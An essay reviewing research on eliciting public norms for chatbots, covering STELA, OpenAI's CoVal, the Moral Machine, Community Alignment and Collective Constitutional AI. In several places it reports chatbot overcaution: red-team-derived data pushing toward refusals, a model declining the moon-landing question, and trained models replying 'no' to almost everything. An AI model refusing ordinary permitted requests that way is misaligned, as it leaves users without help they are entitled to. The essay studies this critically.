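Safety ratings show which conversations people object to, but not what they would like instead. Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *STELA*, used red-teamed examples to start discussions, and then turned the discussions into rules. The study, by researchers at Google DeepMind, went as follows:

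1. Experts on toxic speech listed themes that mattered to each of four groups in the United States: women, Latina/o/x people, African Americans and Southeast Asians.
2. The researchers used these themes for automated red-teaming, in which a language model played both a hostile user and the chatbot. Most of their instructions asked for subtle or well-meaning remarks rather than open abuse.
3. They read through the results, hundreds for each theme, until they had at least one suitable conversation per theme. They wanted ambiguous cases, neither obviously benign nor very toxic, and edited some to make them shorter or milder.
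4. Forty-four people took part in eight focus groups, two for each community. They rated the conversations for appropriateness beforehand, discussed them for 90 minutes, and rated them again. The first group from each community also said what themes were missing, and the researchers added these for the second.
5. Two of the researchers turned participants' complaints and suggestions into rules and merged the similar ones, which left 38. Outside experts checked that the rules were faithful to what participants had said.

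One of the conversations shows what the researchers meant by "ambiguous." A user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a PhD scholarship. The chatbot first says the user is likely to be eligible, then learns that they have worked as a software engineer for five years and says they no longer count as underprivileged. Nothing in the conversation is hateful, and a safety classifier would probably let it through, but participants objected that the chatbot had jumped to a conclusion that might discourage someone from applying. One said it should have admitted that it couldn't tell and referred the user to someone who could.

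Bergman and colleagues compared their rules with those that Anthropic published for Claude, DeepMind for Sparrow and Meta for Llama 2. They sorted the rules into ten categories, six of which appear below. A rule could belong to several categories, so the percentages are shares of all category labels.

| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
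| Impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Humble | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Factual | 10.6% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Respects rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

Counting rules instead of labels gives a similar result. Five of STELA's 38 rules (13%) concern harmlessness, compared with 25 of Claude's 57 (44%). Surprisingly, conversations about toxic speech led to few rules about harm and many about being fair, useful and modest.

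The marginalised communities and the developers were considering different material, so the comparison can't show that the communities care less about harmlessness, or more about impartiality, than developers do. Participants discussed a few conversations about how a chatbot talks to or about people like them. The researchers had already removed the very toxic ones, including many of those most likely to prompt a rule against harm. Developers had no such restriction, and could write rules about weapons or about an AI that seeks power. If nobody in a focus group mentioned the right to privacy, that may be because none of the conversations involved privacy.

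The comparison between communities has the same weakness. Rules about helpfulness made up 26.7% of the labels for the Southeast Asian groups and 9.5% for the women's groups. But each community discussed conversations built from its own themes, so the women did not discuss the scholarship conversation.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to show developers and community members the same conversations, then a second set on other subjects. If the groups differed in the same way on both sets, the difference could reasonably be attributed to the people. If the difference changed with the set, the examples would be at least partly responsible. Both groups would also have to produce rules in the same way, since a focus group may well arrive at different rules from a developer who adapts existing documents.

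The PluriHarms ratings are one reason not to assume that the people made the difference. Features of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, while participants' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%. The first figure is higher because Li and colleagues made the prompts vary widely in harm. They also found further effects when they combined traits with each other and with prompt features. Even so, the prompts affected the ratings much more than participants' traits did.

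Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in the rules are inevitable with so few participants and pre-selected conversations. They suggest giving participants more say in choosing what to discuss.

### OpenAI's subjective prompts

OpenAI's public-input exercise applied the same idea on a larger scale, though most of its prompts were not attempts to break the model. According to Hitzig and colleagues, OpenAI took twelve principles from the February 2025 version of the Model Spec that people might dispute, such as being empathetic, assuming an objective point of view, and not responding with erotica or gore. It used realistic scenarios about these principles as seeds for synthetic prompts. After cleaning, 986 prompts remained, along with about 15,000 rubric items.

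This method suits a company that wants to test its existing rules. It is less likely to uncover a norm that the Model Spec doesn't mention, because every prompt started from something in the Spec.

OpenAI compared participants' views with its Model Spec by building the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that ranks the same four responses participants ranked, but according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around the boundaries of acceptable speech: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

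OpenAI adopted some of the changes that these gaps suggested and deferred or rejected others. Part of its reasoning was that people who judge one response at a time may not consider what would happen if a chatbot gave that response to everyone. For instance, a participant might reasonably accept a persuasive political message written for one user without wanting a chatbot to produce millions of them. Hard examples are good for finding what people will accept in a particular case, but they don't necessarily show people the consequences of a general policy.

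### What 80% agreement means

The 80% figure measures agreement on mostly contentious prompts, because OpenAI had left out most of the prompts people would easily agree on. It is not an estimate of how often people would approve of the Model Spec's instructions in their own conversations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of real requests are as contentious as the ones in the study, and that people would agree with the ranker 97% of the time on the rest. Agreement across real use would be 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 97%, or about 96%. But nobody measured agreement on the rest, and the true figure could be lower than 80% if the model has habits that annoy people in everyday conversations.

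The 80% agreement figure also doesn't mean that a fifth of people reject the Spec. OpenAI does not explain how it scored agreement, but suppose it compared rankings pair by pair. If people split 60–40 on a pair, a ranker can agree with at most 60% of them. So to average 80%, the ranker needed prompts on which the majority made up at least 80% of participants on average. On this reading, participants agreed with each other rather more than one would expect on prompts selected for being subjective, perhaps because some of the four responses were worse than the others.

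The ranker also has to interpret a document that leaves a lot open. OpenAI notes that the ranker's underlying reasoning model was previously trained on human preference data, which probably influences how it interprets the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from what the model learned about people's general preferences rather than from the Spec itself.

The rubric items show more directly what participants wanted. For CoVal, the dataset that came out of the exercise, Hitzig and colleagues produced two versions of the rubrics. The full version keeps all the usable criteria, including contradictory ones, and the core version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. They then tested whether the rubrics could predict people's preferences among new responses. For 140 of the prompts, they had a language model rewrite the participants' top-ranked response twice,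 once to satisfy more of the criteria and once just to make it clearer and more helpful. Then 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, ranked the original and the two rewrites.

The response with the higher rubric score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. The full rubrics ordered 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd's average ranking, and the core rubrics 76%. This second test is easier because averaging cancels out much of the disagreement between individuals. All three versions came from the same popular answer, so many of the choices must have been close, which makes a little over 60% a respectable result.

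On the four original responses, however, the full rubrics matched the crowd's order for only 61% of pairs and the core rubrics for 58%, even though the same people had written the criteria after reading those responses. Hitzig and colleagues warn against comparing the two studies directly because the sets of responses were so different. But the difference in results is a reason to be careful with any such percentage, since it depends on the responses as well as on the prompts and the people. The study tested new responses and new people, but no new prompts.

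OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of prompts influenced the feedback in the exercise as a whole, and the same limit applies to the rubrics. Hitzig and colleagues write that using value-sensitive prompts "shapes which trade-offs are visible".

### Prohibition and controversy

A developer who relied only on studies like these might conclude that people mostly want chatbots to refuse requests and stay out of arguments. Anthropic's early experience shows that this is a real risk. If most of the examples in a study are attempts to misuse a chatbot, participants will mostly express norms about preventing misuse. They will have no reason to mention that they dislike long answers or want the chatbot to admit when its code doesn't work.

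Defenders of hard examples can reply that the question people are asked matters as much as the example. DICES asked raters whether a response was harmful, biased, misleading or otherwise against policy, so they could only object or not object. Anthropic's red-teamers had to pick the worse of two responses. STELA and CoVal also used difficult examples, but they asked people for reasons and better alternatives, and got plenty of positive norms. One CoVal prompt asks for help with adopting a child from Guatemala using forged documents and bribes. Under the core criteria, the response should not give instructions, but should explain the risks, including those to the child, and recommend an expert in Guatemalan adoption law. This is close to the "hostage negotiator" that Bai and colleagues wanted but couldn't get from their data.

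Some evidence also suggests that people can disagree about a response without wanting to forbid it. CoVal's participants could flag any response as unacceptable. When *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) reused the data to study voting methods, it kept only the 319 prompts on which at least one participant had done so. CoVal contains 986 prompts, so it seems that nobody flagged anything on most of them. Flagging was optional, which may explain part of this, but participants were mostly choosing between answers they could accept.

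This reply answers the charge of prohibition better than the charge of controversy. CoVal's participants wanted both sides of universal basic income, which is sensible for a disputed policy, but a chatbot that gave both sides on seat belts would be tiresome and misleading. A developer can avoid this mistake by recording which kinds of cases each norm came from and applying it only to those, but will then need other evidence for all other cases.

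The argument from information, that researchers learn little from easy cases, also holds only once they know what people think about those cases. Until then, the first few answers can be very informative, because people may nearly all agree with each other and still want the model to behave differently. For example, 98% of people might want a chatbot to stop ending every reply with an offer of more help. Participants would find that case easy, but the developer would learn something new from their answers.

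Finding this out takes only a few participants per case. If people are split 70–30 on a case, the chance that ten randomly chosen participants all give the same answer is only about 3%. A researcher could show many ordinary cases to ten people each, and save the hundred-person panels for the cases that divide them. This would keep most of the advantages of hard examples, and participants' disagreements would determine which examples count as hard, rather than a researcher's guess. Researchers should show the two kinds of case to different participants, at least until they know whether a run of harmful examples changes how people judge the next one.

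## The case for widening the range of answers people choose from

Well-chosen prompts are of little use if none of the candidate responses is what people want a chatbot to say. Anthropic's red-teamers, for instance, rarely saw a good reply to a harmful request, so they could rarely choose one. On this view, the responses matter at least as much as the prompt.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model that writes the candidate replies almost never produces a religious one, researchers won't learn how many people want one, however many participants they recruit.

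### Open and closed questions

Survey researchers had to choose between open and closed questions long before chatbots. An open question lets people answer in their own words, while a closed question gives them a list of answers to choose from. Closed questions make answers easy to count, but the researcher has to know in advance what people might want to say. Most comparisons of chatbot responses are closed questions with two to four options.

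Researchers usually test whether the form of a question matters with a split-ballot experiment, which gives different versions to comparable groups. In *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, Schuman and Presser (1977) used national samples to study several choices that question writers make. Some choices mainly changed how many people gave each answer. Others could also change how answers correlated with education, which might mislead a researcher about which groups disagree. Combining several questions into an index did not solve the problem. By the same logic, a developer can't make up for a poor list of responses by collecting more comparisons of the same kind.

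Kalton and Schuman (1982) explain in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* that a split-ballot experiment can show that two versions of an opinion question give different results, but usually not which version is better. A researcher can check the wages people report against a payslip, but there is no such record of their opinions. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) of Schuman and Presser's later book on these experiments recommends starting with open questions and testing a lot. The researcher can then build the closed list from what people wrote.

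### New answers about abortion

The General Social Survey has asked American adults much the same question about abortion since 1972: whether a pregnant woman should be able to get a legal abortion in each of six circumstances, such as rape, poverty or danger to her health. About 40% say yes to all six and so get the same top score. This cluster of top scores helped persuade some researchers that Americans were polarised on abortion.

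In *Updating A Time-Series of Survey Questions*, Cowan, Hout and Perrett (2021) suspected that the old questions missed differences among respondents. They asked nine abortion experts with varied political leanings what surveys should cover, and survey experts turned the suggestions into questions. The 2018 survey included the new questions alongside the old. Two of the new questions, on whether abortion should stay legal and whether the respondent morally opposed it, offered "it depends" as an answer. Others covered insurance and the help respondents would give a friend or relative who had decided to have an abortion.

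"It depends" was the most common answer to both the legal and the moral question. Of those who approved of abortion in exactly half of the six circumstances, 79% answered "it depends" on the legal question. The questions about helping a friend also revealed differences among people with the same score. Only about half of those who had approved in all six circumstances would help pay for the abortion. Of those who had said no in all six, 66% would still offer emotional support and 30% would help with practical arrangements. When Cowan and colleagues combined the old and new questions into one scale, people's scores were spread fairly evenly.

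This wasn't a controlled test of the list of answers, because the questions changed too. The old questions also let people express a conditional view by approving of abortion in some circumstances and not others. The more useful lesson is that people at the same end of the scale seemed to agree only because the available answers didn't let them show how they differed. In the same way, participants who all pick the best of four nearly identical chatbot answers may want quite different things.

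### Whom a self-driving car should spare

The best-known dispute about missing options concerns the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid killing someone. The site collected 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people, according to *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025). Each decision had two options, such as staying on course and killing a child or swerving and killing a woman. The site's creators treated the decisions as a conjoint experiment and estimated how much each feature of the victims affected visitors' choices. Visitors tended to spare people over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. They also favoured women, fit people and people of higher social status.

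In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that visitors to the Moral Machine had no way to say that a car should ignore differences such as gender. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed, one feature at a time. About half, chosen at random, had to say which group the car should save, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally. Among people who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

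In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), the Moral Machine's creators objected to the wording of the options, among other things. The first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. Awad and colleagues suggested that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the third option just as accurately and sound much worse. Bigman and Gray had already run a second study in which the third option did mention killing, and 92.6% of people still wanted cars to ignore gender. But Awad and colleagues pointed out that support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. On one of them, 53.1% now wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it.

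Awad and colleagues also argued that visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it and decided on other grounds. If everyone had done so, the data would indeed have shown no preference about age, but a mild preference that everyone shares can produce the same average as a strong one that a minority holds. If 70% of visitors ignored age, and so saved the younger person half the time, while the other 30% always saved the younger person, the young would survive in 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 100% = 65% of cases. This would look like a mild general preference for the young, although most visitors wanted the car to ignore age.

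People who think the car should ignore a feature may still use it when they choose for themselves. Bigman and Gray's two groups were comparable, so if 97.9% of people prefer equal treatment and 87.7% save women when they have to choose, at least about 86% must do both. These people seem to use gender to break a tie, though they would rather the car didn't. But these respondents had only gender to go on, whereas every Moral Machine decision involved at least two features.

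The creators' best evidence came from a part of the Moral Machine that they hadn't previously published. After 13 decisions, visitors could set nine sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with the middle meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common position was the middle for gender and fitness, but not for age, where people still favoured the young. The sliders clearly contradicted the earlier decisions only on social status, where the decisions had favoured people of higher status. However, each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's own decisions, which may have kept some people close to what they had already chosen.

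The extra option therefore matters a great deal for some features and less for others, and its effect also depends on what the option is. Paulo and colleagues point out that "treat them equally" doesn't tell a car where to steer. They gave 102 people a specific impartial rule instead: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. People chose the impartial rule 76% of the time when it was to stay on course, 67% when it was to choose at random and 61% when it was to alternate.

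Only 41% of answers about age were impartial, compared with 77% and 61% in Bigman and Gray's two studies. The new study was small and differed in other ways, but it gives a reason not to add an option that merely sounds good. Most people would probably pick "a reply that respects everyone's values" over any real reply to a grieving user. A developer would learn more by offering a reply that the chatbot could actually give.

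### Everyday requests in five countries

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, looked for the same problem in ordinary chatbot use. They first studied about 200 people in each of five countries. Participants chose among prepared responses, could describe a better one if none suited them, and wrote their own responses to four more prompts. Two value dimensions stood out in participants' writing, both of which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had earlier derived from the World Values Survey, an international survey.

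- **Traditional or secular-rational:** an emphasis on religion, family ties and authority, or on reason and individual choice.
- **Survival or self-expression:** an emphasis on economic and physical security, or on autonomy, diversity and having a say in decisions.

The main survey had 15,000 participants, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 from each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 prompts about everyday matters, such as who the Normans were or which electronics to buy for a five-year-old niece. Each participant saw 20 prompts, with four responses to each. One response was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers picked the other three by hand from responses the same model had written to reflect different values. Two of these came from opposite ends of a dimension, and the third was balanced. The two dimensions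 above accounted for 70% of the prompts, and the rest concerned either gender roles or individualism and collectivism.

Choosing a secular-rational or self-expression response scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0. Each person's position on a dimension was their average score. People within every country varied widely around the middle, but the countries barely differed from each other. This is surprising because these dimensions explain much of the variation between countries in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the everyday, non-political prompts may explain the result. The discrepancy is a reason to ask people about chatbots directly instead of relying on a general survey of values.

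The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several Gemini and Llama models. GPT-4o compared each model's answer with the balanced response. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people had scores at least as high as the lowest model scores on both dimensions. Nobody in the survey rated the models' answers, so this figure doesn't measure how many people were satisfied with them.

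The main analysis also excludes cases where participants picked the default Llama answer, which they did 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The default answer usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so people often had two options on that side and only one on the other. When Zhang and colleagues put the default choices back, scores shifted towards self-expression, though many people still scored on the survival side.

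Dropping the default choices is defensible, but it leaves the average American with about eight choices out of 20. Five or six of those concern the two dimensions, or about three for each. A score based on three choices varies a lot by luck, even among people with identical values, so some of the apparent diversity must be noise. The 41% would probably also have been higher with the default choices included. The default choices are also informative. Americans offered a wide range of answers chose the default most of the time, perhaps because it was better written or because they didn't want moral views in, say, a gift recommendation. Indians chose it much less often, so a wider range may most help the people whom the default answers suit least.

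### Why sampling more answers doesn't help

Developers usually get several candidates by asking a model the same question several times. The answers differ because the model picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. If the model gives each possible next token i a score z, then at temperature T

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T), summed over all possible tokens j

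Suppose one token scores 3 points higher than another. At a temperature of 1, the model is about 20 times as likely to pick it as the other. At a temperature of 2, it is only about 4.5 times as likely, so unusual words appear more often.

But unusual words don't necessarily express unusual values. At a temperature of 1, all four of GPT-4o's answers to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. The temperature mostly affects the wording of that friendly reply. Zhang and colleagues compared temperatures between 0 and 1 and found that raising the temperature did not consistently widen the range of values. Much higher temperatures tend to produce nonsense.

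At a temperature of 1, a set of four answers from one model contained at least one traditional answer in only 15% of cases, and at least one survival answer in 30%, averaged across the models. Some arithmetic shows how hard it is to fix this by brute force. If each answer independently has a chance q of being traditional, the chance that a set of n answers includes at least one is

coverage = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

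With four answers and 15% coverage, q is about 4%. Reaching 60% coverage would then take 23 answers per prompt, far more than anyone could compare carefully. It would take even more if traditional answers were common for some prompts and almost absent for others.

Using several models widens the range of answers less than one might hope, because the models tend to favor similar answers. Zhang and colleagues call this an algorithmic monoculture. They cite Infinity-Chat, a 2025 collection of 26,000 open-ended prompts from real users, to which different models also often gave very similar answers.

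Changing the language made more difference. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less uniformly, and some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi. When asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, a small Llama model wrote about inclusivity and civic engagement in English, and about free access and saving time in Hindi. Researchers might therefore be able to widen a set of candidate answers by generating some in another language and translating them back, which Zhang and colleagues leave for future work.

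### Negatively correlated sampling

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues tested generating the candidates together. In negatively correlated sampling, including one kind of response in a set makes similar responses less likely to be included. A determinantal point process is one formal way to do this. It gives a pair of equally good items with similarity s (from 0 to 1) a weight of 1 − s², so two identical items have a weight of 0 and never appear together, while two completely different items have the maximum weight of 1.

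Zhang and colleagues used a much simpler method, telling the model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" in a single reply. Because the model writes each response after the previous ones, it can avoid repeating them. For the procrastinating user, GPT-4o now offered to chat in one response, suggested spending five minutes on the task in another, and said in a third that life isn't all about productivity.

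Although the instruction didn't mention tradition, religion or security, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. The models could evidently write such answers but rarely did so by default. Even with the instruction, many sets still had no answer of one kind or the other.

A researcher who needs a particular view in every set can ask for it by name, as Zhang and colleagues did for their survey and OpenAI did when it used responses meant to span realistic opinions. This guarantees coverage of the views the researcher has thought of. A general request for diversity may produce other views, but what counts as diverse then depends on the model.

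### What models learn from each set

A wider range of candidates is useful for training only if a model can learn more from people's choices among them. Zhang and colleagues tested this using the opening prompts from PRISM, whose participants had talked to 21 models. They used 5,463 prompts for training and 608 for testing, with three sets of candidate responses:

- answers that Llama 3.3 70B generated independently at a temperature of 1
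- PRISM's original answers, from 21 models at the same temperature
- answers that Llama 3.3 70B generated together by negatively correlated sampling

GPT-4o stood in for the participants. For each set, it acted in turn as someone who always prefers the most traditional answer, the most secular-rational one, and so on for all four values. The researchers then tried to teach two Llama models each of these preferences, using four methods:

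- **Prompt steering:** show the model ten prompts with their preferred answers, without any training.
- **Supervised fine-tuning:** train the model to imitate the preferred answers.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO):** train the model to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.
- **Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):** have the model write several answers, score them against an answer in the dataset, and reinforce those that score above average.

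Finally, GPT-4o compared the adapted model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means the adapted model expressed the target value no more than the original did. The table gives the results for the larger Llama model after DPO.

| Value to learn | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, negatively correlated answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
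| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the results for the three training methods as a rise in win rates from near chance to around 70–90%. That is fair for three of the values, but win rates for secular-rational values were only about 55–70%. Prompt steering was also less reliable. Negatively correlated sampling gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception was prompt steering towards survival values with the smaller model, where the win rate was 43%, worse than with no steering.

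Independent answers teach a model little because they are often too similar. If two responses are equally traditional, someone who cares only about tradition has no reason to prefer either. In this experiment, GPT-4o could declare a tie, which the researchers then broke at random, and a model can't learn much from thousands of random choices. Loosening the GRPO penalty that keeps a model close to its original version didn't help either. Some models trained on PRISM's original answers ended up replying "no" to almost everything.

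The comparison between the first and third columns of the table is the most convincing, because the same model answered the same prompts and only the sampling method changed. The 21-model comparison is less convincing because PRISM's answers came from older models that were told to be brief, so the answers differed in more than their range of values. However, Zhang and colleagues used the same instructions and length limit when testing the models trained on those answers.

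GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results. This makes the test somewhat circular, but the question was whether a model could learn a given preference from each set, and GPT-4o's preference is adequate for that even if it is slightly unusual. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, GPT-4o scored 86% on the traditional dimension and 78% on the survival dimension. But a judge that applies one value to every prompt is much easier to learn from than a person, who might want a traditional answer about marriage and a secular one about medicine, and might choose a third answer because it is shorter. The experiment shows that a narrow set of candidates can prevent learning, but not how well a model would learn from real people's choices among a wider set.

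### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues then collected such choices in their Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. In the first round of each conversation, participants chose among three negatively correlated responses and one default response. In later rounds, all four responses were negatively correlated. Participants explained 44% of their choices. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same responses.

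The prompts covered a narrower range than the responses. A Llama model wrote the prepared prompts, and its instructions ruled out politics, physical and mental health, misinformation, hate speech and human rights, among other subjects. People care most about how a chatbot behaves on some of these subjects. The researchers also asked participants to write their own prompts about something important to them, and these could cover the excluded subjects. But usually only one person judged the responses to each of these prompts.

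The instructions also told participants to choose by their own preferences and ignore what others might value. The dataset is therefore well suited to personalising a chatbot but provides only indirect evidence about norms. To study norms more directly, researchers could show people the same four responses and ask which one the chatbot should give to a stranger.

### When the list itself is misleading

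Zhang and colleagues chose the value dimensions themselves, though the early open questions gave participants some influence. They acknowledge that they may have missed other dimensions, and that people may have chosen responses for reasons unrelated to values. They describe the evidence that existing datasets are too narrow as strong, but the evidence for their remedy as weaker, because they tested it on only two dimensions. The models they tested are also several generations old, and newer ones may give more varied answers by default or respond differently to a request for diversity.

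An evenly spread list can also mislead participants. For the survey, Zhang and colleagues looked for responses that were clearly distinct and "seemed equally plausible". This is a sensible way to find out what people value in a gift recommendation or a wedding toast. But people may take the list as a hint about which answers are reasonable, and a participant with no firm view may settle on the balanced response because it looks safe. If a user asks about a mole that has changed colour, replies recommending rest, prayer or a herbal cream don't deserve the same standing as one that recommends seeing a doctor.

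Researchers could limit this problem by widening the range only where people disagree about values and keeping false or dangerous answers off the list. Somebody has to decide which questions are about values, and a developer with poor judgment could exclude a view that many people hold. Letting participants reject every response and write what they wanted instead can provide a partial check. Zhang and colleagues allowed this in their early study, but participants in the main survey had to pick one of the four responses.

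## The case for asking about principles instead of examples

However wide the range of candidate responses, a researcher still has to choose them, and that choice can influence people's answers. One way to avoid this is to show no examples and ask what an AI system should do. A participant can suggest a principle that applies to medicine, football and tax law, such as "admit when you aren't sure", without seeing a prompt about any of them.

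People can also write exceptions, conditions and absolute prohibitions into a principle, but they can't express them by choosing between responses. Anyone can read the principle and object to it, which is much harder to do with a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons.

### Aims and predictions

Another argument for principles is that people often know what they want without knowing how to get it. Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, imagine a member of the public, Alice, judging chatbot responses to a user in a health crisis. Alice wants the user to survive, so she prefers the response she thinks will help most. If she is wrong about the medicine, her choice will lead the developer away from what she wants. She may also seem to disagree with someone who shares her aim but expects a different response to help most.

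Konya and colleagues therefore asked the public only about objectives for a chatbot's conversations about mental health. About 300 Americans took part in an online discussion, and GPT-4 drafted objectives from the statements with the broadest support. Seven mental health experts refined the drafts, and about 300 more members of the public voted on them. The experts then helped write rules for how the chatbot should behave to achieve the objectives. Public support for the final sets of objectives was between 96% and 98%, compared with 76% for a mental health policy from an earlier project with a similar process.

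Konya and colleagues suspect that separating aims from predictions explains the difference. But the objectives may also have been vaguer than the policy, and vague statements are easier to support. People can agree that a chatbot should keep a suicidal user safe and still disagree about whether it should keep talking or insist on a crisis line. The researchers had also dropped any objective that 75% or fewer supported.

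The division of labour makes sense when experts know much more than the public about what will work. It still involves examples, though, because the experts rated example responses before suggesting rules.

### Collective Constitutional AI

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt to train a chatbot on the public's principles. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 Americans, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own.

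The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they thought a list of principles couldn't achieve, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". This left 275 statements. Polis then sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted, and the researchers scored each statement s as follows:

score(s) = P(agree with s | group A) × P(agree with s | group B)

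Multiplying the two shares prevents a large group from outvoting a small one. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. The researchers set the cut-off so that the public's list would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic was using for its Claude models.

The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, known as seeds, and took seven directly from ideas in Anthropic's constitution. In pilots without seeds, participants were often confused and made out-of-scope suggestions. Huang and colleagues think the seeds probably didn't make a material difference, because there were so many other statements by the end and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds.

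This is plausible but untested. Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer than 30, before adding their own. The first people to write statements had therefore just read all 21 seeds, and later participants read what those people wrote. Starting two similar groups with different seeds would show how much the seeds affect what people write.

Only about half of the concepts in the final list overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's principles put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities, and over half of them described good behaviour to encourage rather than bad behaviour to avoid. Bergman and colleagues' focus groups had also produced more rules about impartiality than Anthropic, but the conversations they discussed may have caused this. Huang and colleagues found a similar difference without showing participants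 any conversations, which makes it more likely that the public cares more about impartiality than developers' documents suggest.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each list, keeping everything else the same. The two models did about equally well on tests of maths and language understanding, but the one trained on the public's list showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, that model explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other declined to answer.

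But the training still relied on example prompts, and both models used the same set of harmful prompts. Huang and colleagues write that prompts tailored to the public's principles might have been better. They also left the model to settle conflicts between principles. They suggest that future participants should see examples of model behaviour to learn what a principle would mean in practice.

### Letting participants name the dimensions

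Most rating tasks fix the dimensions beforehand, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *CALMA*, tried to let participants come up with their own. They ran a pilot with 11 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and 15 working professionals from India, about a chatbot that teaches history to high school students. It had four stages:

1. **Familiarise:** participants learned how to label text, using examples from an unrelated subject so as not to suggest any answers.
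2. **Interact:** they talked to the chatbot about any history they liked.
3. **Reflect:** they labelled the values they noticed in their own conversations and in a few shared ones, then grouped the labels.
4. **Discuss:** each group agreed on a list of dimensions, with definitions and examples.

The open labels revealed differences that a fixed scale would have hidden. MIT students described the same short account of Thanksgiving as "factual", "dry", "racially biased" and "American viewpoint". The students and the Indian professionals both used the word "bias", but the students mostly meant racial bias and cultural framing, while the professionals emphasised religious and colonial bias.

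The final lists included dimensions that standard chatbot tests don't cover. The students wanted the chatbot to adjust to a reader's level and to say how confident it was. The Indian group wanted it to catch a false premise in a question and to avoid telling pupils what to think.

CALMA replaces the researcher's examples with the participants' own conversations. The students had asked about the American South and the assassination of Malcolm X, and the professionals about colonial rule and Kashmir, so some of the difference between their lists may come from what they happened to discuss. The groups were also small and unrepresentative, and the Indian group ran short of time. A list of dimensions also doesn't establish where on each one a chatbot should be. Two people can agree that emotional tone matters even if one wants more warmth and the other less.

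### Interviews about three divisive situations

Moral Graph Elicitation combines principles and examples. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object that exercises like Collective Constitutional AI reward vague statements. That exercise produced the statement that the AI "should always do the right thing", which nobody would oppose but developers could not use. The researchers wanted people to say what they would attend to in a particular situation, and tried this with a sample of 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation.

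1. Each participant picked one of three situations: a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, or a user who asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used.
2. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked what an AI should consider in its reply. If the participant offered a slogan such as "abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made in their own life, or about someone they admired.
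3. The chatbot summarised the answer on a "values card", a title with a short list of things to pay attention to, which the participant could edit.
4. Participants read stories in which someone moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew a link from the first value to the second.

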